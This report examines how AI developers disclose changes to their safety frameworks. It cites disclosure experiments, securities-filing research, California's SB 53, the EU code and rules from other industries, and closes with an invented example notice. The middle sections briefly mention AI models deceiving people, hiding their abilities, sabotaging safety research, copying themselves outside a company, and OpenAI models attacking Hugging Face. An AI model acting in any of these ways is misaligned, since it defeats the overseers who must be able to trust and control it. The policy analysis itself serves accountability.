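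A developer could fix much of this problem by stating that its list of changes is complete. Leaving a commitment off the list would then amount to claiming that it had not changed, and readers could check that claim.

### Silence, complexity and vagueness in the laboratory

Unravelling also requires readers to think through the steps in the table. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this. In the game, a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. Players in both roles also reported their beliefs about the others.

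Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, which builds on this experiment, explains that these receivers partly ignored the link between what a sender knew and whether the sender disclosed it.

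In the restaurant example, suppose diners never get past the first row of the table and keep expecting a score of 3 from any silent restaurant. The restaurants with 4 and 5 display their certificates, those with 1 and 2 don't, and the one with 3 has no reason to care. The two worst restaurants average 1.5, but diners pay them as if they had scored 3. To profit from silence in this way, their owners only need to guess correctly that diners will give them the benefit of the doubt.

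Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when players did not get repeated feedback. Readers of safety frameworks are mostly in that position, because someone who trusts an incomplete changelog may never find out what was missing. Each sender in the game also had only one thing to disclose, whereas a framework contains dozens of commitments. This makes it harder for readers to infer what was left out. Regular audits of notices would give them some of the missing feedback. A VoxEU column on consumer markets similarly recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

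Senders who are required to disclose information can still make it hard to understand. In a second experiment by the same researchers, *Complex Disclosure* (2021), senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. For example, a truthful report of the number 3 could be written as "3" or as "8 − 6 + 4 − 3". Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, which was profitable because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. *Complex Disclosure* suggests that receivers may not have realised why a sender would choose a complex report, or may have been overconfident about their ability to understand one. Overconfidence would be more troubling for change notices, since a reader who wrongly believes that he has understood a notice has no reason to look at the policy.

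A developer that publishes a long or difficult notice may have nothing to hide. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* examines real companies' reports and finds that one intuitive theory, that managers with better news choose more informative disclosure, can't readily explain the complexity of those reports. It also cites a survey in which some chief financial officers admitted that they "do not mind 'fuzziness'" when they disclose bad news. Some managers evidently do use unclear wording to obscure bad news, but a reader can't tell which ones from the wording alone.

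Vagueness is a third option, between silence and a clear statement. In an experiment reported in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders profited from making their messages vague, at the expense of receivers who didn't think about why a message might be vague. Requiring precise messages made them easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything.

About a third of the changes in Zhu's audit had a vague line in the notice that at least told readers where to look. If developers could respond to a ban on vague notices by leaving those lines out, readers might know less. A requirement to be precise therefore works only alongside a requirement to mention the change.

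### Edits that investors missed

These games leave out journalists, competitors and reputations. For evidence from real companies, the best comparison is the annual and quarterly reports that US-listed companies must file. Like safety frameworks, these are long public documents that a company mostly copies from the previous version and then edits. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) examines filings from 1995 to 2014 to find out whether the edits contained news and whether investors noticed.

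The researchers compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. The Jaccard measure is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The researchers' example starts with the sentence "We expect demand to increase." Adding "worldwide" before "demand" gives five shared words out of six, or 0.83. Changing the sentence to "We expect weakness in sales" gives two out of eight, or 0.25. Cosine similarity also accounts for how often each word occurs, and gives 0.91 and 0.40 for the same two changes. The third measure counts the fewest operations needed to turn one text into the other, and the fourth counts the words that a program such as Microsoft Word marks as changed.

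Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five equal groups by similarity, then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the group with the fewest edits and betting against the group with the most. The table shows the extra monthly return, adjusted in some cases for common explanations such as company size.

| Which edits they counted | How much less the companies with the most edits returned |
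|---|---|
| The whole report, with every company weighted equally | 0.18 to 0.45 percentage points a month |
| The whole report, with companies weighted by market value | 0.34 to 0.58 points |
| Management's discussion of results | 0.11 to 0.22 points |
| Edits about litigation | More than 0.71 points |
| The section on risks | Up to 1.88 points |

The largest figure, more than 22% a year, appears in the paper's summary but is one of the less secure. Cohen and colleagues describe their results for separate sections as suggestive, not definitive, because they varied with the method. The results for whole reports are firmer because all four measures of similarity gave the same pattern, and the gap remained when the researchers left out the unusual years 2000, 2001, 2008 and 2009.

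The study found that share prices did not detectably move in the days around the filing. The losses came over the following months, as the news behind the edits became public. Companies that heavily edited their reports also tended to have lower profits and more bankruptcies later.

Baxter International, a medical products company, is their main example. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pumps. In its report for 2009, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned the pumps nearly three times as often. The share price didn't react when Baxter filed that report on 23 February 2010. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and that Baxter was recalling its own. The price fell by more than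 20% in about two weeks.

Earlier studies had also found that prices no longer reacted to edited reports, and concluded that the reports had become less useful. The later losses are good evidence against this, because edits that contained no information could not have predicted them. Inattention is a better explanation, and the researchers tested it in two other ways.

The first test used records of who downloaded which reports from the regulator's website. When a larger share of the people who downloaded a company's new report also downloaded the previous year's, prices reacted sooner and the edits predicted later returns less well. The effect was statistically significant for only two of the four measures of similarity, so the test supports the explanation but does not prove it.

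The second test is more relevant to change notices. About a third of the reports included phrases such as "compared to last year", and the slow decline in share prices was concentrated among the other two thirds. This suggests that investors noticed a change more easily when the company compared the old and new situations. But companies chose whether to make comparisons, and those that did may have differed in other ways. The phrases also mostly introduce comparisons of business results, which are simpler than a change to a safety commitment.

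Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) kept their main figures in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*. Their data end in 2014, and the effect should have shrunk if investors who read the paper started trading on edits. Sun, from a trading group at the University of California, San Diego, later found that a strategy based on the paper had better risk-adjusted returns from January 2020 to June 2026 than a fund that tracks the US stock market. This is only weak evidence that the effect has lasted, because the test appeared on a trading platform's website and beating one fund over six years doesn't show that the edits were the reason.

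Similarity scores would be a poor way to judge changes to a safety framework. Suppose a developer changes "we will delay release" to "we may delay release" in a document that already uses both "will" and "may" elsewhere. The developer is no longer committed to a delay, but the Jaccard score for the whole document stays at 1, as if nothing had changed. A routine reorganisation of the same document could lower several similarity scores considerably.

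The study also doesn't show that companies meant to hide anything. They had put the bad news in a public document, as the law required, and the researchers suggest that the threat of lawsuits over omitted bad news may explain why 86% of the edits were negative in tone. The narrower lesson for AI developers is that even professional investors, who can lose a lot of money by missing an edit, missed many. Most readers of safety frameworks have less at stake, and no later change in a share price would alert them to what they missed.

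### When candour costs more than silence

A developer that announces a weaker commitment can expect criticism for it. One that says nothing will face the same criticism only if someone finds the change. A simple calculation shows when silence is the cheaper choice. Let C be the cost of the criticism for the change itself, q the chance that someone discovers an unannounced change, and P the extra cost of having hidden it. Silence then costs q × (C + P) on average, while candour costs C. Candour is cheaper only if

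P > C × (1 − q) / q.

If outsiders discover one silent change in five, the added penalty for hiding a change has to be more than four times as large as the criticism of the change itself to make silence the worse choice for the developer. If they discover four in five, the penalty only has to exceed a quarter of that criticism. If critics treat announced and hidden changes alike, there is no added penalty, and the developer can expect less criticism by staying silent unless discovery is certain.

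The chance of discovery seems to depend on how well known the commitment was. Reporters noticed within a day or two when Google removed its pledge on weapons and when OpenAI removed its ban on military uses, so neither company could have expected silence to keep the change hidden for long. Few people would look for the two words that Meta cut from the scope of its framework in March 2025. Zhu listed that cut in his audit eighteen months later. A developer therefore has most to gain from silence when the commitment is obscure. Examples like these can't give a value for q, though, because they include only changes that somebody found.

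Critics have sometimes written that Anthropic "quietly" made changes that it had announced or explained, and they used the same word for OpenAI's silent change to the rules on fine-tuned models. If a developer expects critics to say "quietly" whether or not it discloses a change, it has one less reason to write the changelog entry.

Comparisons between companies can also penalise the more open one. A journalist who looks for weakened commitments by reading change notices will find them only at developers that admit to them. xAI, which has published no notices for its framework, would appear to have weakened nothing. Anyone ranking developers on this should count the weakened commitments in the policies themselves, as Zhu did.

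Readers can give developers a reason to disclose changes without going easy on those that are honest about a bad decision. If readers forgave every candid developer, a company could weaken any safeguard it liked as long as it wrote a frank blog post. Instead, they can criticise a change just as strongly whether or not the developer announced it, and add a separate criticism if the developer hid it. They also need to check notices against the policy text, because making hidden changes more likely to be discovered does more to discourage silence than harsher criticism of the few that come to light.

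The calculation also leaves out the benefits of candour. A candid developer can give its own reasons before anyone else describes the change. Williams and Freund softened their criticism of version 3.0 partly because Anthropic was open about it. Readers who catch a developer in one omission may stop trusting its other notices, including those that report real improvements. Some of the people who draft notices also want them to be accurate regardless of the consequences.

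How much these incentives influence AI developers is unknown. Zhu found that notices described changes that weakened a policy more vaguely than changes that strengthened it, as one would expect if developers wanted to avoid criticism. However, much of that difference came from Google DeepMind, and other explanations also fit.

### Innocent explanations and how to test them

The simplest alternative explanation for an omission is a drafting error, where someone compiles the notice from memory or an early draft and misses a colleague's later change. Such errors should affect good news as well as bad, and a developer should be willing to correct them once someone points them out.

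Readers can easily misjudge whether omissions favour the developer. Suppose a notice omits six changes and all six are weakenings. If half the changes in the revision were weakenings, this would happen by chance about 1 time in 64. If 80% were weakenings, it would happen about 1 time in 4 (0.8<sup>6</sup> = 0.26), and the pattern is weak evidence of bias. Even a lopsided pattern may have an innocent cause, because authors remember the sections they spent months adding better than the sentences they deleted. To rule out forgetfulness, one would need to know whether the author had a complete list of changes, such as an internal redline, and left out the weakenings anyway.

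Legal caution is another possible cause. A lawyer may advise a developer not to describe what a change means, because a court or regulator could later hold the company to the description. Research cited by Cohen and colleagues found that companies more likely to face lawsuits edited the cautionary language in their reports more from year to year, and didn't remove the old warnings when the risk fell. If legal caution is the reason for a vague notice, the developer's notices about stricter policies should be vague too, since it may also fail to live up to those. Legal caution doesn't easily explain why a developer would write "we now test every month" about an improvement but "we have refined our approach" about a change that weakens the policy.

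Security can justify leaving out details. For example, a developer that has stopped using a particular defence against theft has good reason not to reveal which one. But this justifies omitting details from the notice only if the policy omits them too. If the old and new policies are both public, an attacker can compare them, and a vague notice mainly hides the change from readers with less time and motivation. If the details are secret, the developer can still say that it has relaxed a security requirement and is withholding the specifics. An outside reviewer who has seen them could confirm that the reason is genuine.

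Of the possible reasons for omitting a change, an honest disagreement about what is material is the hardest to test. OpenAI may have left its footnote on fine-tuned models out of its notices for this reason. One test is whether the developer applies the same standard to good news. If it lists a renamed committee or a slightly longer staff training course but omits the removal of a duty to test, it isn't leaving things out because they are small. A developer could make this easier to judge by publishing its definition of a material change before it revises the policy. Outsiders could then apply the definition to both versions and check whether their list of changes matches the developer's.

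## What laws and other industries require of a change notice

Developers have little legal reason to publish a definition of a material change. California requires them to justify material changes to their safety frameworks but does not define "material". The European Union's code of practice covers every change but lets developers keep most of the explanation from the public. Accountants, listed companies and drug makers work under older rules that are stricter on some points.

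### California's 30 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to companies that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

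The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The definitions section defines twelve other terms and uses "material modifications" only in a rule on how to count the computing power that went into a model. Lawmakers handled changes to models better, by requiring a developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. They could have required the same explanation for changes to the framework, which would have given outsiders a standard to apply.

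The law doesn't require a comparison with the old text either. If a developer made outside tests optional, it could justify the change with a sentence about advances in the science of outside testing. Readers would have to find the old version to learn that the tests had been required, and the law doesn't require the developer to keep that version online.

SB 53 lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it, which is too late for anyone who wants to object before a weaker rule applies. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a revision before it takes effect. SB 53 also leaves unclear whether the old or the new text binds the developer between the change and its publication. If the new text does, a developer accused of breaking a rule could reply that it had already changed the rule but not yet published the change.

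A separate rule bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. A change notice is a statement about managing risk, so one that calls a loosened safety rule a clarification might break the law. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so good faith alone doesn't excuse a careless notice.

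The ban has less force against a developer that publishes no notice. Zhu found none for xAI's revision of 30 June 2026, in which the company weakened 24 commitments. If any of these changes was a material modification, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July. It may have published one that Zhu didn't find, or it may think none of the changes was material. Without a definition of "material", outsiders can't easily show that such a judgment is wrong.

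Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues that this does little to deter companies as large as Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. The law may not last in its present form, because in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. It proposed no federal duty to publish a safety framework in their place.

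New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to bring it close to California's law, and it appears to contain the same 30-day rule on material modifications. It is stricter in other respects. A developer will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and can face a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

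### The European Union's changelog

Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can choose whether to sign the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

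For "any update" of their framework, signatories must provide a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". This goes further than California's rule, which covers only material changes and requires a reason but not a description.

The required level of precision is open to argument, and the measure on changelogs gives no example of an adequate entry. Microsoft's changelog line about its "update cadence" arguably describes how and why the policy changed, but not in which direction. However, signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its objective of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Someone assessing risk needs to know whether a safeguard has become stronger or weaker, so an entry that omits this seems to fall short on that reading.

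The public may never see the changelog. A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, the complete framework and each update within five business days of approving it. The signatory only has to publish a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary may omit anything that would undermine the signatory's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not specify that it must include the changelog.

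Signatories have similar duties for individual models. They must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities or tendencies. If they made the change deliberately, they must reassess the risks and finish the updated report before releasing the changed model. The updated report must include a changelog that explains how and why the report changed. But the report goes to the AI Office, so ChatGPT users who want to know why the model has started behaving differently still depend on OpenAI's release notes.

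The Code also requires a signatory to check at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework, and to record any failures and the reasons for them. These checks could reveal a change in practice, such as a developer no longer keeping a promise that is still in its framework. But the Code's publication rule covers only frameworks and model reports, so a developer can keep the checks private.

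### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 was about the wording of a framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

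Within days, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have these in place before the release.

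OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. It had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the rule's wording was "ambiguous". It acknowledged that the wording could suggest it needed these safeguards whenever it used a High cybersecurity model internally. But it said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

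The condition makes some sense, because a model that can break into computers but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to succeed in copying itself outside the company or sabotaging research. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed.

But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. Since April 2025, it had listed long-range autonomy among the areas where it was still developing tests. So on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a result it could not reliably measure. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for working independently.

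The system card itself contains some evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and found it still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This is closer to long-range autonomy than one would expect from OpenAI's reply, though working for a long time on an assigned task is different from secretly pursuing one's own goal.

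If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's description suggests that the company lacked them. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguard for internal use should.

OpenAI called its note an explanation of what it had meant. But it accepted that readers could have understood the old text to require the safeguards in every case, so the note in effect loosened the framework without changing its wording. It was a fairly good change notice in that OpenAI gave both readings and published it on the day of the release. But OpenAI placed it poorly, at the end of a technical section of a system card, where someone following changes to the framework would be unlikely to look.

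OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute. SB 53 allowed it to add the condition to its framework before the release and publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to do little more than choose a safety plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary instead of violating it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and objected that OpenAI had neither updated its plan before the release nor admitted to breaking it.

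The law's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, not a company's failure to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what the disputed sentence required. In February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### One developer with two frameworks

The Midas Project's complaint depended on the Preparedness Framework being legally binding. Some developers now have a separate document for legal purposes, and the legal requirements for changes may apply only to that document.

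Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. In version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If the compliance document is Anthropic's only framework under the law, the law did not require Anthropic to publish a justification for that change. Anthropic did explain it, but a less open developer could have said nothing.

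OpenAI made a similar division with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says there that the document is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's code. The document differs from the Preparedness Framework on basic questions.

| Question | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm counts as severe? | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
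| Does it cover manipulation of voters? | No, since April 2025 | Yes, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
| What happens if a model reaches the highest level of cyber capability? | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. | OpenAI may approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. |

A journalist who asks whether OpenAI's safety framework covers election interference could therefore get either answer, depending on which document they open.

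The last row of the table became important in July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Johnston both thought a model OpenAI was using internally had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin asked whether OpenAI would put Critical safeguards in place before going further. He was relying on a promise that is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the document OpenAI had named as its legal framework two months earlier.

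A company can have legitimate reasons to keep two documents. The laws use their own definitions of catastrophic risk, and a company might want to promise more than the laws require. If every sentence of a detailed policy could lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers would probably make the policy vaguer. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Separating the documents lets OpenAI keep ambitious promises in one of them, but it also lets the company withdraw those promises with fewer legal consequences.

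The division may protect developers less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented procedures "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both fit that description, whatever the companies call them, so a prosecutor could argue that they are binding too. The company could answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has published one. OpenAI's position is a little weaker because it wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

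The ban on misleading statements is also broader than the duty to justify changes, because it covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. Anthropic could break the law by publishing a seriously misleading note about its Responsible Scaling Policy, even if the policy were entirely voluntary.

OpenAI's legal document has the stronger rule on change notices. In it, OpenAI promises to record material changes, with justifications, in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. This goes beyond SB 53, which requires a justification but no list of changes. The law also penalises developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI's promise to keep a changelog is legally binding.

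California's 30-day rule doesn't clearly cover the Preparedness Framework, which is the document most people discuss. If OpenAI adds the condition about long-range autonomy to the framework's next version, it could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

### What four older rules add

**Accounts.** Companies in much of the world follow International Accounting Standard 8 (IAS 8) when they change an accounting policy. Suppose a company values its unsold goods as if it sells the oldest first, then switches to using their average cost. Last year it reported a profit of $100 million, which would have been $92 million under the new method. The company must describe the switch, restate last year's profit as $92 million and disclose the $8 million adjustment. IAS 8 allows a voluntary change only if the new method gives reliable and more relevant information, and the company must explain why it does.

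Readers therefore learn what difference the new policy makes to a case they already know. A developer could do the same by stating whether its current models would cross the old version of a threshold and whether they would cross the new one. This would have been useful in July 2026, when Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research a week before the date METR's verdict on its models applied to. A developer often can't express the effect as a number, but IAS 8 allows for this too, by requiring a company that can't calculate an adjustment to explain why.

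International accounting rules also define "material", which SB 53 does not. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. The standard-setters' examples of obscuring include vague language and scattering information about one subject across a report. Under such a definition, Anthropic's vague note on its weapons threshold in version 3.3 could count as a fault, just as an omission could.

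Under IAS 8, companies don't have to restate earlier results when they only change an estimate, such as how long a machine will last. If a company can't easily tell whether a change is to a policy or an estimate, it treats it as a change of estimate. This is a weakness because doubtful cases get the lighter treatment, much as AI developers tend to describe doubtful changes to their safety frameworks as clarifications. But the company must still disclose the nature and amount of the change.

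**Ethics codes.** US-listed companies report important events on Form 8-K. Item 5.05 of the form applies when a company amends the parts of its ethics code that cover its most senior executives and financial officers. The company has four business days to describe the amendment and give its date, a much shorter deadline than California's. It can do this on the form or, if it has told investors to look there, on its website. It doesn't have to report "technical, administrative, or other non-substantive" amendments. AI developers might want a similar exemption for minor edits.

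The item's more valuable part covers waivers. If a company lets one of these executives depart from the code, it must disclose what it allowed, to whom and when, even though the code hasn't changed. The rule also covers implicit waivers, where an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. It dates from the reforms that followed the collapse of Enron, whose board had set aside its ethics code so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company.

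An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to report any release of a model without a safeguard its framework called for. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to decide within days whether to report an exception or claim that none had occurred, and to do so where readers knew to look. The rule would not have settled what OpenAI's disputed sentence meant. The existing item is weak on amendments, because companies need only describe them briefly, without giving a reason or showing the old wording.

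**Drug labels.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the full label that doctors use for a prescription drug to begin with a page of highlights. Under the heading "Recent Major Changes" on that page, the company lists any substantive changes to five parts of the label: the boxed warning, approved uses, dosage, the conditions in which patients must not take the drug, and other warnings. Each entry gives the section's name and number and the month of the change, and stays on the label for at least a year. In the body of the label, a vertical line in the margin marks new or modified text.

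A doctor sees the list without opening a second document, which participants in tests of credit-card notices often failed to do. The one-year rule also helps someone who consults the label only occasionally. Most AI developers put the changelog at the back of the framework or on another page, so a reader who arrives three months after a revision may not realise that anything has changed.

The list is much less informative about what changed. A reader can't tell from an entry such as "Dosage and Administration (2.1)" whether the recommended dose rose or fell. Zhu would code this entry as partially announced. The company can draw the margin line beside new text, but not beside a sentence it has deleted without replacing. This would be a serious fault in a safety framework, where the deleted sentence may be the most important change.

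Drug companies have less opportunity to hide a loss because the FDA generally has to approve important changes to a label. As an exception, a company may add or strengthen a warning based on new safety information before the FDA approves the change, but it generally has to wait for approval before weakening one. An AI regulator could similarly let developers tighten a framework immediately but require a notice period before they loosen it. This would answer Greenblatt's objection to the timing of Anthropic's security change without slowing improvements. Developers would still need to classify changes that tighten some parts of a framework and loosen others, and Zhu's rule of treating these as weakenings would be the cautious choice.

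**Promises to consumers.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. In February 2024, it warned AI companies that it might be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data more freely and reveal this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. One earlier case involved Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, did so anyway, and later changed its privacy policy to allow it. In 2004, the company agreed to get people's consent before applying such changes to information it already had. It also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

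The FTC first considers what people relied on when they gave a company their data. Publishing an accurate new policy doesn't excuse a company for breaking an earlier promise, and a misleading omission can count as deception. The FTC's power may therefore be broader than California's ban on misleading statements.

The Gateway case is harder to apply to a safety framework, because Gateway's customers had handed over their information under the old promise, whereas few people choose a chatbot because its developer has promised to test for help with biological weapons. The FTC would have a stronger case if a business had bought access to a model because of a particular safeguard and the developer then quietly removed it. The FTC's 2024 warning is also guidance, so the agency would have to prove unfairness or deception in each case.

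### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Old text shown | Effect stated | Reason required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "material modification" of the framework | 30 days after the change | No | No | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Apparently the same | Apparently the same | No | No | Yes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
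| EU code of practice | Any update of the framework | With the update; five business days to inform the AI Office | No | "How" the framework changed | Yes | None in the code; fines under the AI Act |
| IAS 8 | A change of accounting policy | The next financial statements | Old policy described, past figures restated | Yes, in money | Yes | Depends on the country |
| Form 8-K, item 5.05 | A substantive amendment or a waiver | Four business days | No | Only the "nature" of the change | No | Action by the securities regulator |
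| Drug labels | A substantive change to one of five sections | In the new label, for at least a year | No, but a line marks new text | No | No | The company may not sell a mislabelled drug |
| FTC | A quiet, retroactive change to a promise | Before the change applies to existing data | No fixed form | The company must not mislead | No | Orders, with fines for breaking them |

None of these rules requires a company to print the old wording beside the new. IAS 8 comes closest, because describing a change of accounting policy means identifying the old and new methods and showing the difference between them. The three AI rules all require a company to give a reason for the change, but readers can't judge that reason unless they know what changed.

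The older rules also rely on auditors to examine restated accounts and on the FDA to review labels. The EU's AI Office could check changelogs in the same way, as Zhu suggested. In California, readers outside government have to make the comparison themselves, and if they find an omission, they can only complain to the Attorney General.

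## A clear change notice written out

A developer could do most of this comparison for outsiders in about a page. The example in this section is invented, including the company (Larkfield), its Heron models and all the figures.

Larkfield sells fine-tuned models for tasks such as legal research and customer support. It used to promise to test every fine-tuned model for dangerous capabilities before release. Under version 5 of its safety framework, it must test only those whose fine-tuning took more than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model. Of the 40 fine-tuned models that Larkfield released last year, 31 were below this limit.

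### The vague version

Larkfield might announce the change like this:

> Version 5 of our safety framework adds a compute threshold for fine-tuned models. The threshold makes our requirements clearer and lets us focus testing on the models most likely to have gained new capabilities.

Nothing here is clearly false, but Larkfield presents the removal of a requirement as a new threshold, so Zhu would code the change as only partially announced.

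Heron Legal users would have no reason to suspect that the next version might reach them untested. A business customer might keep telling its own clients that "Larkfield tests every model". A journalist could reasonably report that Larkfield had introduced a testing rule, as if it had none before. Employees might not realise that the rules now allow a colleague to skip a test.

Researchers and regulators would probably look up version 4 and see that the rule had become weaker. But they couldn't tell how much weaker, because only Larkfield knows how much computing power it used for each model. Even a redline would not show that the new rule exempts more than three quarters of last year's models.

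Real developers have handled similar rules this way. The closest case is OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models, which the company's changelog doesn't mention. Anthropic also dropped a rule in version 3.0 of its policy. The rule had called for a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with efficiency, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Zhu found that Anthropic announced its new schedule, a Risk Report every three to six months, without mentioning that it had removed the old rule.

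### The clear version

For a release note, Larkfield needs one sentence and a link to the full notice:

> From 1 March, we no longer have to test every fine-tuned model before release. Under the new rule, we could have skipped testing for 31 of the 40 fine-tuned models we released last year.

The full notice is for researchers, regulators and anyone else who wants to judge the change.

> From 1 March, we no longer have to test every fine-tuned model for dangerous capabilities before we release it.

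| Section 3.2 until 28 February (version 4) | Section 3.2 from 1 March (version 5) |
|---|---|
| "We will test every fine-tuned model for dangerous capabilities before we release it." | "We will test a fine-tuned model for dangerous capabilities before we release it if its fine-tuning used more than 1% of the computing power that trained the original model." |

> This change weakens our testing commitment and doesn't strengthen it for any model. We released 40 fine-tuned models last year and tested all of them. Under the new rule, we could have released 31 of them without a test. For one of those 31, a chemistry tutor, a test led us to add safeguards before release. Of the three fine-tuned models we plan to release between March and June, we will test Heron Code, which is above the limit. We don't intend to test Heron Legal and Heron Support, which are below it. We changed the rule because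 each model takes about two weeks to test, and the tests of the other 30 smaller models found nothing new. We expect to spend the time on longer tests of new models, but our framework doesn't require this. The strongest objection is that a little training on the wrong data can make a model dangerous, so computing power is a poor guide to risk. The chemistry tutor supports this objection, and under the new rule we could miss a similar model, but we think the risk is small enough to accept. Our head of safety proposed the change, our board approved it on 22 January, and we published this notice on 30 January. We will follow the old rule until 1 March and have met it for every release so far. We must still test every model that we train from scratch, and we have not changed the safeguards that apply when a test finds a danger. This is the only material change in version 5. We call a change material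 if it alters what we must do, for which models, by when, or who decides or checks. We link to a redline of version 5 against version 4 and to the full text of version 4.

Users of Heron Legal may never see either notice, because Larkfield will publish both before it releases the new version. Larkfield should therefore also say in the release note, "We did not test this model for dangerous capabilities, because its fine-tuning was below our 1% limit."

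### What each part rests on

Some parts of the notice have evidence or a legal rule behind them, though often from another field. Others rest on judgement.

| Part of the notice | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| What is no longer required, in the first sentence | Developers fully announce weakenings less often than strengthenings, and many card customers missed details in a second document. | Audit and interviews, but the exact position is a judgement |
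| Old and new clauses side by side | A table of changes doubled the small share of shoppers who could give a new interest rate. | Experiment on credit-card notices |
| Direction of the change | For a third of the changes in Zhu's audit, the notice identified the subject but not what had happened to it. | Audit |
| Number of past cases affected | Companies restate last year's profit when they change an accounting policy. | Rule from another industry |
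| Current or planned models affected | None | Judgement alone |
| Reason | California and the EU code require one. | Rules for AI developers |
| Strongest objection | None | Judgement alone |
| Who approved it | EU signatories must document who is responsible for severe risks, but needn't name them in a notice. | Mostly judgement |
| Effective date | All eight people in one round of credit-card interviews got the date wrong. | Interviews |
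| What has not changed | Many people thought a merger of OpenAI's usage rules had banned medical answers. | One case |
| Statement that the list is complete | Readers can draw conclusions from silence only if they know what it means. | Economic theory |
| Redline and old text | The redline marked all five changes in the one revision where Zhu tested this. | Audit of one revision |

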